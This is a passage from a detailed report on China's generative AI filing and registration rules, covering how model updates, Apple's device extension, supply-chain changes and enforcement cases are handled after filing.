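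Apple's filing originally covered only phones. On 9 November, Shanghai's cyberspace office announced that the service had added "two types of scenario", Apple tablets and Apple laptops, and had completed filing. Beijing Daily reprinted the announcement as *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板和苹果笔记本电脑两类场景* (2026). The text does not use the legal term for a change (变更). Officials also use its phrase "completed filing" (已完成备案) for first filings, so the wording does not show whether Apple changed its existing filing or made a new one.

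#### Whether Apple's is the change that the CAC counted

The CAC did not name the service whose filing changed, so any link to Apple is an inference. The main evidence is that Shanghai announced Apple's extension eleven days before the CAC reported one filing change. The extension also changed information that was already public, because the CAC had announced the service in July as a phone service. Apple's tablets and laptops can't be among the three new on-device services in the same notice, since the CAC describes all three as phone services.

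The dates leave some doubt about whether the change the CAC counted is the extension Shanghai announced. The CAC's count ends on 31 October, nine days before Shanghai's announcement. Apple's first filing became public seven days after completion, so a similar delay could explain the gap if officials completed the extension at the end of October. If they completed it in November, it belongs in the CAC's next notice, and the counted change concerns another service.

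#### Devices and models

Apple completed the filing for the new devices before it released the service publicly in China. Kuai Keji reported that Apple opened a test version to Chinese developers and users on 4 November, as part of the phone system iOS 27.3, and planned the full release for December. Versions for tablets and laptops might be released at the same time. Article 24 would have let Apple report a change within ten working days after making it. Apple's timing looks more like obtaining clearance before release, as generative AI services do for their first filings.

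NetEase's technology desk pointed out in July that a completed filing does not mean users can use the service yet. An outsider who wants to date an update therefore needs both the official notice and the company's release date.

The notices contain less about the models behind Apple's service. Shanghai's announcement mentions only the two types of device. According to ifeng, Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. Kuai Keji gives 31 October, almost four months after the first filing, as the date of an agreement to connect Alibaba's Qwen to Siri, the writing tools and image recognition.

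Apple may have described Qwen in its original filing, since companies can prepare such a connection long before announcing it. Officials may also have treated Qwen as another company's filed model, which can be subject to lighter rules. The public record shows that Apple added laptops, but not which models its filing covers or whether those models changed between July and November.

The service will probably change again. Kuai Keji's list of functions in the November test version includes text rewriting, photo editing, notification summaries and live translation, but not the full conversational Siri that Apple offers abroad. Adding a general chatbot to the Chinese version would extend the service's functions much more clearly than adding a laptop. If Apple adds a chatbot and no notice records the change, that would be good evidence that the CAC's published count omits even important extensions,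 unless the original filing already covered the function.

#### The date in the filing number

Apple's filing number, Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, appears to contain a date, 16 June 2025, followed by a serial number. That date is almost thirteen months before Apple completed the filing, so it probably marks an earlier step, such as the day officials opened the case. If so, Apple's review took more than six times as long as the two-month average that Beijing reported in February 2026.

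The number therefore does not show when officials accepted the service or which version they accepted. Kuai Keji mentioned no new number when it reported the extension to tablets and laptops. If the old number still applies, the same number now covers a wider service than it did in July.

### Why so few changes appear

Estimating how many updates the list should contain helps in judging the possible explanations. If every service filed by the end of August replaced its model once a year, there would be about 185 replacements every two months. Many of those services may be inactive, but if only one in ten replaced its model once a year, there would still be about 19 every two months.

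#### Companies may file new versions as new services

A company could make a first filing for each new generation of its model, and the CAC would then count the new version among its additions. This can't be the whole explanation if model replacements are common. The CAC recorded only 133 new filings in September and October, too few to cover 185 replacements even if every filing was for a new version of an older service.

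The explanation is more plausible if only a small number of services are active. About 19 of the 133 additions could easily be new versions, and the totals would look the same. But the known names give little support to this explanation. For example, the names of Alibaba's two filed models for Qwen have no version numbers, and the models appear to be for different kinds of content, not successive generations.

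#### Provincial offices may handle updates informally

The informal contact that Bit Wise described may let provincial officials look at a new model, or agree that it needs no review, without creating an entry that the CAC counts. Beijing's office alone accounts for about 26 percent of filings nationally, so an informal practice there would affect a large part of the market.

Informal contact with officials would completely explain the low count, but this is hard to test because the contact would not be visible to the public. It matters for oversight because, if such contact is common, officials know much more about current models than the list suggests. If it is rare, the list and the confidential files behind it may be equally out of date.

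#### The CAC may not publish the changes it receives

This explanation has better evidence, because one change in two months is fewer than we would expect from company name changes alone. A provider could submit a new risk assessment, list of training datasets and set of test questions without making its short public entry wrong, so the CAC might accept all of them and have nothing to correct on its list.

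Some changes may also go into the separate algorithm registry, where a company that has filed its generative model in both systems could amend the description of its algorithm. The CAC's notices on generative AI services would not include that amendment, because they count only changes to generative AI filings. They also don't count changes to the 955 registered applications.

If Apple's extension was the counted change, it fits this explanation well. Adding tablets and laptops made the CAC's earlier public announcement incomplete, but replacing the model inside the phone service would not have.

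#### Companies may not file their updates

On the narrow reading of Article 24, many companies may be updating their models lawfully without filing anything. Others may be leaving plainly wrong entries uncorrected. The published count does not separate the two groups, so it can't measure how many companies break the rules.

The most likely explanation is that some changes are filed but not published, and that companies never file some updates. Even routine company changes are almost absent from the record, so some filed changes must go unpublished unless nearly all companies neglect to file them. Companies leave other updates unfiled because the rules do not clearly require a filing for a new model, and because the filed descriptions are so general that they remain accurate after most updates. Informal contact may contribute to both, but the notices provide no way to estimate its share.

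The CAC could settle much of this by also publishing in each notice how many amendments it received and how many of them involved a different model. It would not have to name the companies that made them.

### DeepSeek, ERNIE and Qwen

Releases by three well-known developers show how little of a model's history appears in these records.

DeepSeek's service had completed its filing by early April 2025, according to Xinhua. The company launched a new generation, DeepSeek V4, in April 2026. *互联网行业 2026 年 5 月投资策略* (2026), an investment report by Zhang Lunke, Chen Shuyuan and colleagues at the brokerage Guosen Securities, lists the firm's 26 April commentary on the launch. The commentary's title highlights V4's million-token context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

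If DeepSeek put V4 into its public chatbot immediately and treated this as a change in its filed information, its ten working days ended around mid-May. The CAC's notice for May and June lists 120 new filings and the following notice lists 124, but neither lists any changes. These national totals are compatible with three explanations. V4 may be among the new filings, officials may have accepted it without publishing anything, or DeepSeek may have concluded that its existing filing was still accurate.

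Baidu's chatbot has been on record since the first approvals in August 2023, as TechNode reported in *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). Baidu introduced ERNIE 4.0 that October and ERNIE 4.5 in March 2025. On 9 April 2025, Xinhua still called the filed service "Ernie Bot". The name identifies the product, so it remained correct when Baidu replaced the model behind it.

The August 2023 approval can't have been based on tests of ERNIE 4.5, which Baidu released more than a year and a half later. Officials may have tested ERNIE 4.5 separately, but the public record contains only the chatbot's approval and a later statement that the chatbot is filed, with no entry between them linking the earlier model to ERNIE 4.5.

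Alibaba's Qwen shows why the dates in these numbers can't be reliably matched to model releases. The Qwen app's online number contains the date 12 May 2025, about two weeks after Alibaba released its Qwen3 models. The number is for the app's registration, however, not a model filing. Apple's case suggests that such a date may mark the start of a procedure, which Alibaba could have begun for reasons unrelated to Qwen3.

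A better test would be to compare dated copies of the CAC's full list from before and after each major release. For example, a second DeepSeek entry soon after April 2026 would support the idea that companies file new generations as new services. If the list still had only the old entry, unchanged, that explanation would become unlikely for DeepSeek, although an informal review would still be possible.

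### Practice on new versions

Little published guidance explains when a new version of a model needs a new filing, and what exists describes administrative practice rather than law. The Guangzhou guide repeats the duty to change and cancel filings but explains only how to complete a first filing or registration. It tells companies that fail the national review to start again, but that instruction does not cover a company that has passed and later replaces its model.

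The guide gives a telephone number for questions about filing and registration in Guangdong, and Beijing's office has a line for advice and applications. A company with a new model can therefore ask its local office before release, but other companies don't see the answer. Practice may differ between provinces and change quickly, so advice given to one company may not apply to another.

The official notices suggest that the CAC accepts at least some changes to existing generative AI filings, since it counted one change separately from the new services. Shanghai's handling of Apple also suggests that a company should contact officials before it extends an on-device service to another type of device. Neither case shows what happens when a company installs a new model but keeps the same product, functions and devices.

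For such an update, a careful company would compare the new model with everything in its confidential filing, including the training data and the risk assessment. It would then ask the local office whether it wants an amendment, a new assessment or a complete new filing. If the office wants none of these, the company would keep a written record of the question and the answer. Its public entry would not show whether it had asked.

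## Applications built on another company's filed model

When a supplier updates a filed model, the new version also reaches the applications that other companies have built on it. Each application may have its own registration and a public label naming the model, and both can stay the same while the application's answers change. Official guidance explains how to register the application but contains very little about later changes to the underlying model.

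### How an update reaches an application

Suppose a travel company adds a chatbot to its app and pays a supplier for the answers. When a user asks a question, the app sends it to the supplier's API along with a model name. The supplier runs that model on its own servers and returns an answer. If the supplier installs new weights under the same name, the next user gets an answer from the new model, even though the travel company hasn't changed its app.

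Whether an application switches to a new model version can therefore depend on the name it uses to call the model. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *本地大模型API使用文档*, the instructions for a campus interface, gives two names for GLM-5.1, "glm" and "glm-5.1". If the university later connected "glm" to a newer version, every program using that name would switch to it, while programs using "glm-5.1" would keep the old version until the university withdrew it. For DeepSeek V3.2, the university lists only "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", which contain no version number.

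An operator that downloads open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to run, has more control over when its model changes. Its copy stays the same until the operator replaces it, so the developer can't change it without the operator noticing, but the operator must also install the developer's safety fixes itself.

### What the operator submits

The Guangzhou guide limits application registration to covered services for the public that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means". Cui, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a filing guide produced with the support of a Beijing law society, list what the operator submits:

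- a form covering the product, its use of the model, its safeguards and a safety assessment
- a description of the filed service that it calls, with supporting evidence
- the user agreement and privacy policy
- a safety management policy, including standards for blocking unlawful content
- blocked keywords and test questions
- test accounts and access to the interface

Neither guide requires the separate security assessment report. The operator still has to assess its product, because the form has a section for the assessment and officials test the application. The Guangzhou guide uses one list for both filing and registration, which includes data annotation rules, while Cui and colleagues leave them out for registration. An operator that has done no training would have little to put in them.

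The CAC's notices assign registration to local offices, as GMT8 Press reported in November 2025. According to Cui and colleagues, the provincial office checks the documents, tests the product and reports successful cases to the national CAC, and the operator then receives its online number. These accounts are compatible if the local office decides and the national office keeps the record, but neither explains whether the national office can reject a case that the province has accepted.

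*The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), written for a consultancy that sells help with these procedures, notes that there is no uniform national checklist or processing period and advises companies to allow several weeks to several months. Its examples from the CAC's list for May and June 2026 include Beijing's 12345 citizen hotline, customer service at the ride-hailing company Didi and the NetEase Youdao dictionary. Users cannot tell from these names which model produces the answers.

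An application's public label is supposed to show the filed model's name and filing number. The CAC requires this, as does a Beijing notice carried by the financial news service 智通財經 (2025). The label links the application to a filing but need not identify the version of the model in use.

### Where direct use ends

The official description of registration depends on the term "directly call" (直接调用). The Guangzhou guide does not define it, so some technical arrangements fit the description more clearly than others.

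| What the operator does | Likely procedure | Strength of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an unchanged filed model through its interface | Registration | Strong: CAC notices and the Guangzhou guide |
| Adds a system prompt, a standing instruction sent with every question | Registration | Moderate: fits the official wording, and Sabio agrees |
| Adds document retrieval, which finds relevant texts and sends them with the question | Usually registration | Weak: Sabio advises asking the local office |
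| Fine-tunes the model | New generative AI filing | Fairly strong: Cui and colleagues state this directly |
| Hosts downloaded open weights without changing them | Probably a new generative AI filing | Weak: mainly Sabio's advice |

Cui and colleagues reserve registration for companies that call a filed model without making "any adjustment". They require a new filing when a company fine-tunes a model or carries out "secondary development" (二次开发) and offers "the adjusted model" to the public. Read strictly, "any adjustment" could include even a system prompt, but "the adjusted model" suggests that the model itself has to change. A system prompt telling the travel chatbot to recommend trains before flights doesn't change the model's weights, so the company should still be able to register.

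Document retrieval is a harder case because the added texts can determine most of an answer. Officials may regard the travel company's own hotel descriptions as ordinary product data, but a library of medical or political texts could lead the model to give answers that nobody tested when the supplier filed it. In *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), Sabio writes that retrieval often qualifies for registration, depending on the product's design and the local office's review. Sabio also warns that changing a model's safety layer may require a full filing, even if the operator presents the product as an application.

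Sabio advises a full filing for any open model that a company hosts independently for public use. An operator that downloads a filed model's weights could argue that the phrase "or other means" lets it register instead, since it directly calls the model on its own server. This argument is weak because the filing covers the developer's service, including its filters and complaint procedures, and the operator has copied only the model.

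TC260's 2024 document allowed a service to be built on a third party's foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) only if that model had completed its filing. The 2025 national standard has no such clause. Registration still depends on a filed model, but the standard no longer expressly requires a company making its own full filing to start from one. Cui and colleagues nevertheless treat building on an unfiled foreign open model as a common compliance failure. They advise companies to prefer filed models and ask suppliers for proof of filing.

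An application built on another company's model can go through the full national filing instead of registration, as Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant did. The Beijing municipal government reported that the assistant used Skylark, a model from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. Mercedes-Benz may have fine-tuned Skylark or combined it with other systems, either of which would explain the stricter procedure. The announcement names Mercedes-Benz as the developer of the assistant's model, which is consistent with either explanation.

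### Four changes in the supply chain

The model's developer and the application's operator can both be providers under the Interim Measures, because the definition includes those that offer generative AI through an interface, so each has its own duties. Article 17 covers filing an algorithm and changing or cancelling that filing, but it does not mention registering an application. It is therefore unclear whether the deadline of ten working days applies when a registered application changes. If the operator also has an algorithm filing, the deadline does apply to the information in that filing.

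#### The supplier upgrades the model behind the same interface

Under Article 24, the supplier must notify the CAC of an upgrade only if it changes the supplier's filed information. It remains unclear whether a change to the weights alone does so. The national standard also calls for a new safety assessment if the update is important.

None of these rules expressly requires the supplier to notify the operator. The nearest requirement in the national standard is that interface suppliers publish a summary of their models and algorithms in the documentation. An upgrade could make this summary wrong, but a vague summary might remain accurate, and the operator would have to check the documentation to notice a correction. The standard recommends but does not require naming the foundation model.

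Contracts may not solve the problem. The June 2024 version of the user agreement for Zhipu's model platform (*大模型开放平台用户协议*) requires customers to know and follow Zhipu's interface documents, guides and notices, so customers have to keep up with what the company publishes. Sabio recommends a stronger clause requiring the supplier to notify the operator if the model's architecture or filing changes.

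The operator has no clear duty to tell its local office about an upgrade. If its registration names the old version, that entry becomes wrong, but the guides provide no procedure or deadline for correcting it. The public label can remain accurate because the supplier's model name and filing number may not change.

The operator is still responsible for its own service. The national standard's clause on reassessment applies to service providers in general, so the travel company should arguably repeat its assessment after an important upgrade too, but it can't if it doesn't know about the upgrade. It could reduce this risk by asking for a numbered model version, or by sending the interface the same set of questions every week and comparing the answers.

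The rules are stricter for companion services. Xie and colleagues explain that providers of these services must assess major changes caused by new technology and report to the provincial office. This probably applies even when the change results from a supplier's upgrade that the provider did not choose.

#### The operator switches to another filed model

When an operator chooses to switch to another supplier's model, the CAC's and Beijing's notices require it to update the public label. If a travel company changes suppliers but leaves the old filing number on its product page, users and officials will look up the wrong model.

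When an operator switches models, the description and evidence it submitted for registration are no longer accurate. A cautious operator would contact its local office before switching, but neither guide specifies whether the office should amend the registration or require a new one. Sabio warns that registration does not automatically cover a new model. Some review is reasonable because officials tested the application with the first model, and the second may respond differently to the same system prompt and filters.

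An operator that expects to switch models could describe two filed models in its first registration and have officials test the application with both. The description would then stay accurate whichever of the two the operator used. This would suit a chatbot that sends easy questions to a cheap model and harder ones to a more capable model, although the guides do not discuss such arrangements.

The suppliers may also need to correct their filings. According to Cui and colleagues, a technology supporter uses the algorithm filing form to report the name of its service, how customers access it, whom it serves and how often. A supplier that named the travel company as a customer would have to amend its entry under Article 24, but one that wrote only "app developers" would not. If suppliers named their customers, officials could use these entries to find the applications that depend on a faulty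 model.

#### The operator fine-tunes the model

Suppose the travel company trains the model on its past conversations with customers. Cui and colleagues advise that a company that does this must make a generative AI filing as a new service, even if the original model already has one. The company therefore has to go to the provincial office before launch and then through the national review. This requirement comes from how officials apply Article 17, which does not mention fine-tuning. The guides do not explain what happens to the old registration.

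No filing rule requires the operator to tell the supplier, though their contract or the model's licence may. The operator will probably need the supplier's help anyway, because a full filing includes information about training data and the operator knows only the data it added. The operator also states on the filing form whether it used a filed model. If it did, officials could rely partly on their earlier review, but Cui and colleagues do not mention any shorter procedure.

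An institution can track this dependence with an internal form such as Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026). Teams that fine-tune a model use it to give the model's name and official website, and to state whether the model comes from China or abroad and whether they obtained it commercially or as free open source. If the model has a filing, they must add the company that filed it, the date and the filing number.

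Teams that only call a model through an interface are not asked for this information on the form. The form also has no separate field for the model version, so an entry could stay the same after an upgrade. Adding the version and the date of the last check would make each entry more useful for tracking updates.

The filing system treats updates inconsistently, because the amount of official review depends more on which company makes a change than on how much the model's behaviour changes. A travel company that lightly fine-tunes a supplier's model needs a full new filing, while a supplier that replaces all its model's weights may not even have to amend its existing one. The difference has some justification, because the travel company is taking responsibility for a model for the first time and officials already have a file on the supplier.

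#### The supplier's filing lapses or ends

The published rules set no expiry date for filings, so a filing is more likely to end when the supplier closes its service and cancels the filing under Article 24. Warning the companies that depend on the model would be a sensible part of the "appropriate arrangements" required by the article, though the article does not expressly mention it.

If the supplier switches off its interface, the travel company will notice immediately because its chatbot will stop working. The greater risk is that the interface keeps working after the filing has ended, perhaps because the supplier has moved its customers to another model. The application then no longer meets the condition for its registration, which was that it call a filed model, and its label shows the number of a cancelled filing.

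The guides do not specify whether the registration ends automatically, how long the operator has to find a replacement, or whether it must tell its local office. The operator would not be able to spot a cancellation from the CAC's cumulative totals, so it depends on the supplier's notice or its own checks. Sabio advises operators to confirm that a supplier's filing is still current after model updates and to prepare an alternative in case the supplier withdraws.

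A company that has made its own filing for a fine-tuned or self-hosted model can probably continue its service if the original developer cancels its filing, since nothing in the guides makes one filing depend on the other. However, the company will have to find and repair new faults in the model on its own.

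## Supervision and penalties after filing

After a service completes its filing, officials can inspect it, order corrections, suspend it, fine the provider and, in some cases, cancel the filing. The recommendation provisions set the same penalty for failing to file a change as for failing to file at all. Published enforcement has concentrated on services that never filed and on harmful or unlabelled content, and no company is known to have been punished for an outdated filing.

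### Inspections after filing

Officials can inspect a service without suspecting a breach. Under Article 28 of the recommendation provisions, in the translation by Creemers and Webster, the CAC and the authorities for telecommunications, policing and market regulation can assess an algorithm, suggest corrections and set a deadline for them. The provider must keep network records and give the inspectors technical and data support. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also requires generative AI providers to explain their training data, annotation rules and algorithms. An inspector could therefore ask a company which model its chatbot now runs and compare the answer with the self-assessment in the filing.

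The police also inspect AI companies, under Order No. 176 of the Ministry of Public Security. On 6 December 2026, the ministry's cybersecurity bureau published advice based on these inspections, *生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护*. The bureau described filing as an entry procedure that does not prove a service is safe, and reminded companies that build on a filed model to complete their own registration and security assessment. It also warned that a written policy may count against a company that can't prove it followed the policy. The national standard requires a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after important model updates, so this warning could apply to a company that has the procedure on paper but no assessment records.

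The bureau also published results from police inspections of registered AI models and services across the country during 2026, which Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*. More than 60 percent of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had not implemented the multi-level protection scheme, which grades computer systems and sets security requirements for each grade. The bureau did not name the companies or disclose how many it had inspected.

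These figures show that official scrutiny continues after filing, but not whether the data problems already existed when the companies filed or came from later retraining.

### What an unfiled change can cost

The rules on filing set these penalties:

| Breach | First response | If the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file, to file a change or to display the filing number (recommendation provisions, Article 31) | Warning or public criticism, and an order to correct | Suspension of "information updates" and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
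| Obtaining a filing by concealing facts or submitting false materials (recommendation provisions, Article 33) | Cancellation of the filing, with a warning or public criticism | The same suspension and fine; Article 33 requires a serious case |
| Breaching the Interim Measures where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty (Article 21) | Warning, public criticism or an order to correct | Suspension of the service |

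If a company replaces its model without making a required change filing, officials first issue a warning and set a deadline. If the company then files the change, it normally pays no fine. A company unsure whether an update needs a filing therefore has little financial reason to file before officials ask.

The maximum fine is only about US$14,300. Guangzhou's Haizhu district offered companies rewards of up to twice that amount for completing an algorithm filing. Suspension would hurt a large service much more than a fine. The phrase "information updates" refers to new content, not new versions of a model. It fits a news feed, but its meaning for a chatbot is unclear because every answer is new content.

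It is also uncertain whether officials can impose this fine on a generative AI service. Article 21 of the Interim Measures, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), refers to penalties in laws and administrative regulations, and otherwise allows nothing more severe than suspension. The recommendation provisions are departmental rules, which rank below both. But the provisions also cover algorithms that generate content, so an office could apply their Article 31 directly. A company could reply that the Interim Measures are more specific and contain no fine.

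Under Article 33, officials cancel a filing that a company obtained by deception. The article fits well when a company gives officials a cautious model to test while planning to release a different one. A company that files truthfully in March and replaces the model in June did not obtain its filing by deception, and has at most broken the duty to file a change. Officials also cancel a filing when a company closes its service without cancelling the filing, or when it loses its business licence or has its website closed for serious violations.

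Article 33 does not specify whether a service must stop operating once officials cancel its filing. If Liu is right that algorithm filing is only record-keeping, cancellation alone should not end the service's right to operate. For a generative AI service, cancellation would probably end that right anyway, because officials expect these services to complete their filing before launch.

### Higher fines under the Cybersecurity Law

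Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised some fines far above the level in the filing rules. According to the Law Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties can now be fined up to 2 million yuan, up from 100,000, if the neglect has grave consequences, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical information infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan, which applies when the consequences are especially grave, such as the loss of the infrastructure's main functions.

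CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment* describes a similar increase for prohibited content. An operator that fails to stop transmitting such content can be fined up to 2 million yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, and the people directly responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan.

Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers to this law, so the higher fines can apply to a chatbot. They depend on harm or security failures, not on the accuracy of a filing. If an update caused a chatbot to reveal many users' private conversations, the company could be fined up to 2 million yuan for the leak, whether or not it had reported the new model. If it replaced the model without reporting it and nothing went wrong, the higher fines would not apply.

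The amended law also has a new article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power. This article, Article 20, sets no penalty for an outdated filing.

### Services that launched without filing

Local offices have published several cases against companies that skipped the procedures before launch. They usually summon the company to a formal meeting (约谈), where officials tell it what it did wrong and what it must do.

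In March 2026, the internet regulator in Sanya, Hainan, summoned a company that had offered a covered recommendation service without a security assessment or a filing. MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026) reports that the company had to correct the problems immediately and complete its filing by a deadline. The regulator faulted it for not completing the filing before it offered the service, although Article 24 allows ten working days after launch. If officials apply that stricter timing to first filings, a company can't safely assume they will accept late reports of major changes.

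In the same month, the regulator in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, summoned a generative AI provider that had not registered its AI application or carried out the required safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

Zhu and Lü (2026), lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, describe a similar case in *企业AI备案了吗？* without naming the company or the place. The company had connected its product to a filed model through an API and believed that the supplier's filing was enough. Local officials disagreed during a special inspection and told it to complete the filing or registration its product needed. Zhu and Lü use the case to argue that the filing requirement, once a rule on paper, is now actively enforced.

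None of the three accounts mentions a fine. Officials gave the companies a chance to supply the missing paperwork, as the rules provide.

Chongqing's regulators went further, penalising four AI providers for illegal generative services and content violations under both the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. The cases appeared in a half-yearly enforcement update. According to Yin and colleagues, missing filings and content violations often occur in the same case because the CAC is especially likely to take down an unfiled service if it has many users or generates illegal content.

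### Campaigns on algorithms and AI misuse

Much Chinese internet enforcement takes the form of campaigns, in which the CAC sets targets for a few months and local offices look for violations. From 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025, the CAC ran a campaign on recommendation algorithms with the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. Cai Ming, a lawyer at Guantao, describes it in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. The targets included feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content, manipulated rankings, harm to delivery and other platform workers, and charging different customers different prices for the same thing.

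Companies had to check themselves against an official list. For repetitive feeds, for example, the list covered users' control over their interests, the management of user tags, measures against addiction and the protection of personal information. These checks concern how a live algorithm works, so they could reveal a harmful update even if the filing was still accurate. An algorithm could also pass them when its filing was out of date.

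Shanghai's part of a national campaign on AI misuse covered missing filings. From late April 2025, the city's regulator focused on six kinds of violation, including unregistered AI services, tools that digitally undress people, and unauthorised copying of faces or voices. By 12 June, the authorities had removed more than 820,000 posts, penalised more than 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The totals do not separate unregistered services from the other violations.

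#### The 2026 campaign

The CAC began a larger campaign, "Rectifying the Chaos in AI Applications" (整治AI应用乱象), in April 2026. Zhu and Lü explain that failure to file or register large models was one of the main targets of its first phase. The wording covered services that "should have filed but did not" (应备未备) and those that "should have registered but did not" (应登未登). Neither phrase describes a service whose filing is out of date.

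In the first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They also penalised more than 26,000 accounts and took down over 1,300 listings for AI goods. CRI's *위법·불량 정보 600만 건 이상 정리… 중앙인터넷정보판공실, AI 응용 혼란 정비* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had removed more than 6 million items of content. The 14,000 figure covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing.

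The second phase concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The CAC's statement on this phase, reprinted by People's Daily Online in September, did not list missing filings among the main problems. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported more than 5.61 million removed items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The count of removed items is lower than July's, so it can't cover the whole campaign. The two sets of figures can't safely be added together because it is unclear which periods they cover.

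Officials also directed the companies behind four of the best-known chatbots to check their own products. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) names ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The companies had to improve how they recognise and block content harmful to minors. According to Xinhua, they also tightened their review of training data and output.

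To improve its blocking, a company has to change its filters, its model or both, so officials were in effect ordering updates to filed services. Yet the CAC mentioned no changed filings in its notice for July and August, and counted one in the next. Either officials did not treat these improvements as changes to filed information, or they accepted them without reporting them publicly.

### Harmful and unlabelled output

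Other cases concern content labelling. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) identifies these rules as a main reason enforcement intensified. Digital Policy Alert records that on 12 February 2026 the CAC published a group of "typical cases" against platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content. In April, regulators punished three more platforms with inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

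Yin and colleagues report the most serious known case, the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic content that the AI had generated. This is probably the case that *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, describes as the first in China in which an AI provider received a criminal sentence over obscene content. The appeal hearing took place in January 2026.

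An update can create this kind of liability even if the company has met every filing duty. If a companion app switches to a model that is more likely to write sexual scenes, the authorities can act on the scenes themselves without proving that the model differs from the one in the filing.

### Removals by app stores

App stores can remove an unfiled product faster than a regulator can complete a case. On 31 July 2023, an app store, probably Apple's, announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps. It cited the missing licence and tighter government rules on deep synthesis and generative AI. Han Kun reported that the store also advised developers to seek professional help in complying with the deep synthesis provisions. The Interim Measures did not take effect until two weeks later, so the store was relying on the earlier rules.

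The removals were a company's decision, not an official penalty, and the stated reason was a missing permission. The notice contained no accusation that the apps had produced harmful answers or changed their models.

During the 2026 campaign, the app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo introduced stricter checks on developers and rechecked apps they already listed, according to Xinhua. A recheck can find an app whose provider has never filed or that shows no filing number. It is less likely to find a new model, because most chatbots run on the provider's servers, where the provider can replace the weights without sending the store a new version of the app.

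### No known penalty for an outdated filing

Sorting the cases by the reason for action gives this result:

| Reason for action | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing filing, registration or assessment | Sanya and Wuxi in March 2026; the unnamed company in Zhu and Lü's account; the app removals of July 2023; part of Shanghai's 2025 campaign and of the first phase in 2026 |
| Harmful or unlabelled output | The labelling cases of February and April 2026; Alien Chat; the second phase of the 2026 campaign; most of Shanghai's 2025 campaign |
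| Illegal services and content violations together | Four providers in Chongqing |
| Training data or system security | The police inspections of 2026 |
| Outdated filing | None known |

The algorithm campaign of 2024 and 2025 concerned the behaviour of live algorithms and does not fit any of these groups.

A Chinese-language search found no penalty for an unfiled change. The search did not cover penalties for running a different model from the one filed or for displaying a false filing number. None of the cases in the table is known to involve either, but this is weaker evidence than a search for such penalties would provide.

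### Why published cases are a biased sample

Authorities choose which cases to publish. "Typical cases" are meant to teach other companies what to avoid, so they tend to involve conduct that is clearly wrong and easy to explain, such as never filing. A dispute over whether a fine-tune changed "filed information" is harder to explain, and publishing it would require officials to take a position on a question the rules leave open.

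Campaigns add to the bias, because local offices find what the CAC has told them to look for. A missing filing is also easy to detect, since an official can open an app, look for its filing number and search the public list. To detect an outdated filing, the official would have to compare the live model with confidential documents.

Detailed figures are also scarce. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* called figures from Shanghai's regulator "a rare glimpse" of local enforcement. The national totals count deleted posts and penalised accounts but don't show which article a company broke.

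There are also too few individual cases to rule out penalties for outdated filings. Only three of the single-company cases above, those of Sanya, Wuxi and the unnamed company, clearly concern filing or registration. Even if a third of all such cases in China were about updates, a random sample of three would include none about 30 percent of the time. These three were not chosen at random, so the absence of update cases among them is even weaker evidence.

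### Informal compliance or little policing

Officials may secure compliance informally, which would explain the lack of update cases. Bit Wise's interviews suggested that the CAC and providers stay in touch after launch. The four chatbots' self-checks show that regulators can obtain changes from large companies without a formal penalty. The rules encourage this, since a company that corrects a problem by the deadline usually avoids a fine. Apple completed the filing for tablets and laptops before the planned public release, which suggests that a large company with an obvious change will go to the regulator first.

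The other explanation is that officials rarely enforce the duty to report changes. This fits the evidence that the campaign targeted missing filings but not outdated ones, and that a new model is difficult to notice from outside. It also fits the police results. If more than 60 percent of the inspected companies had problems with training data, for which the rules are fairly detailed, it is hard to believe that nearly all companies quietly comply with this much vaguer duty. The argument would be weaker if the police had mainly chosen companies they already suspected.

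Informal contact alone is a weak explanation for the gap. The Sanya and Wuxi cases ended in a summons, one of the mildest measures, and the authorities still made them public. If officials often summoned companies over unreported models, a few of those cases should probably have appeared too. They would have stayed hidden only if officials handled outdated filings even more quietly than missing ones. That is possible for minor updates but less likely for a company that had repeatedly ignored the duty to report.

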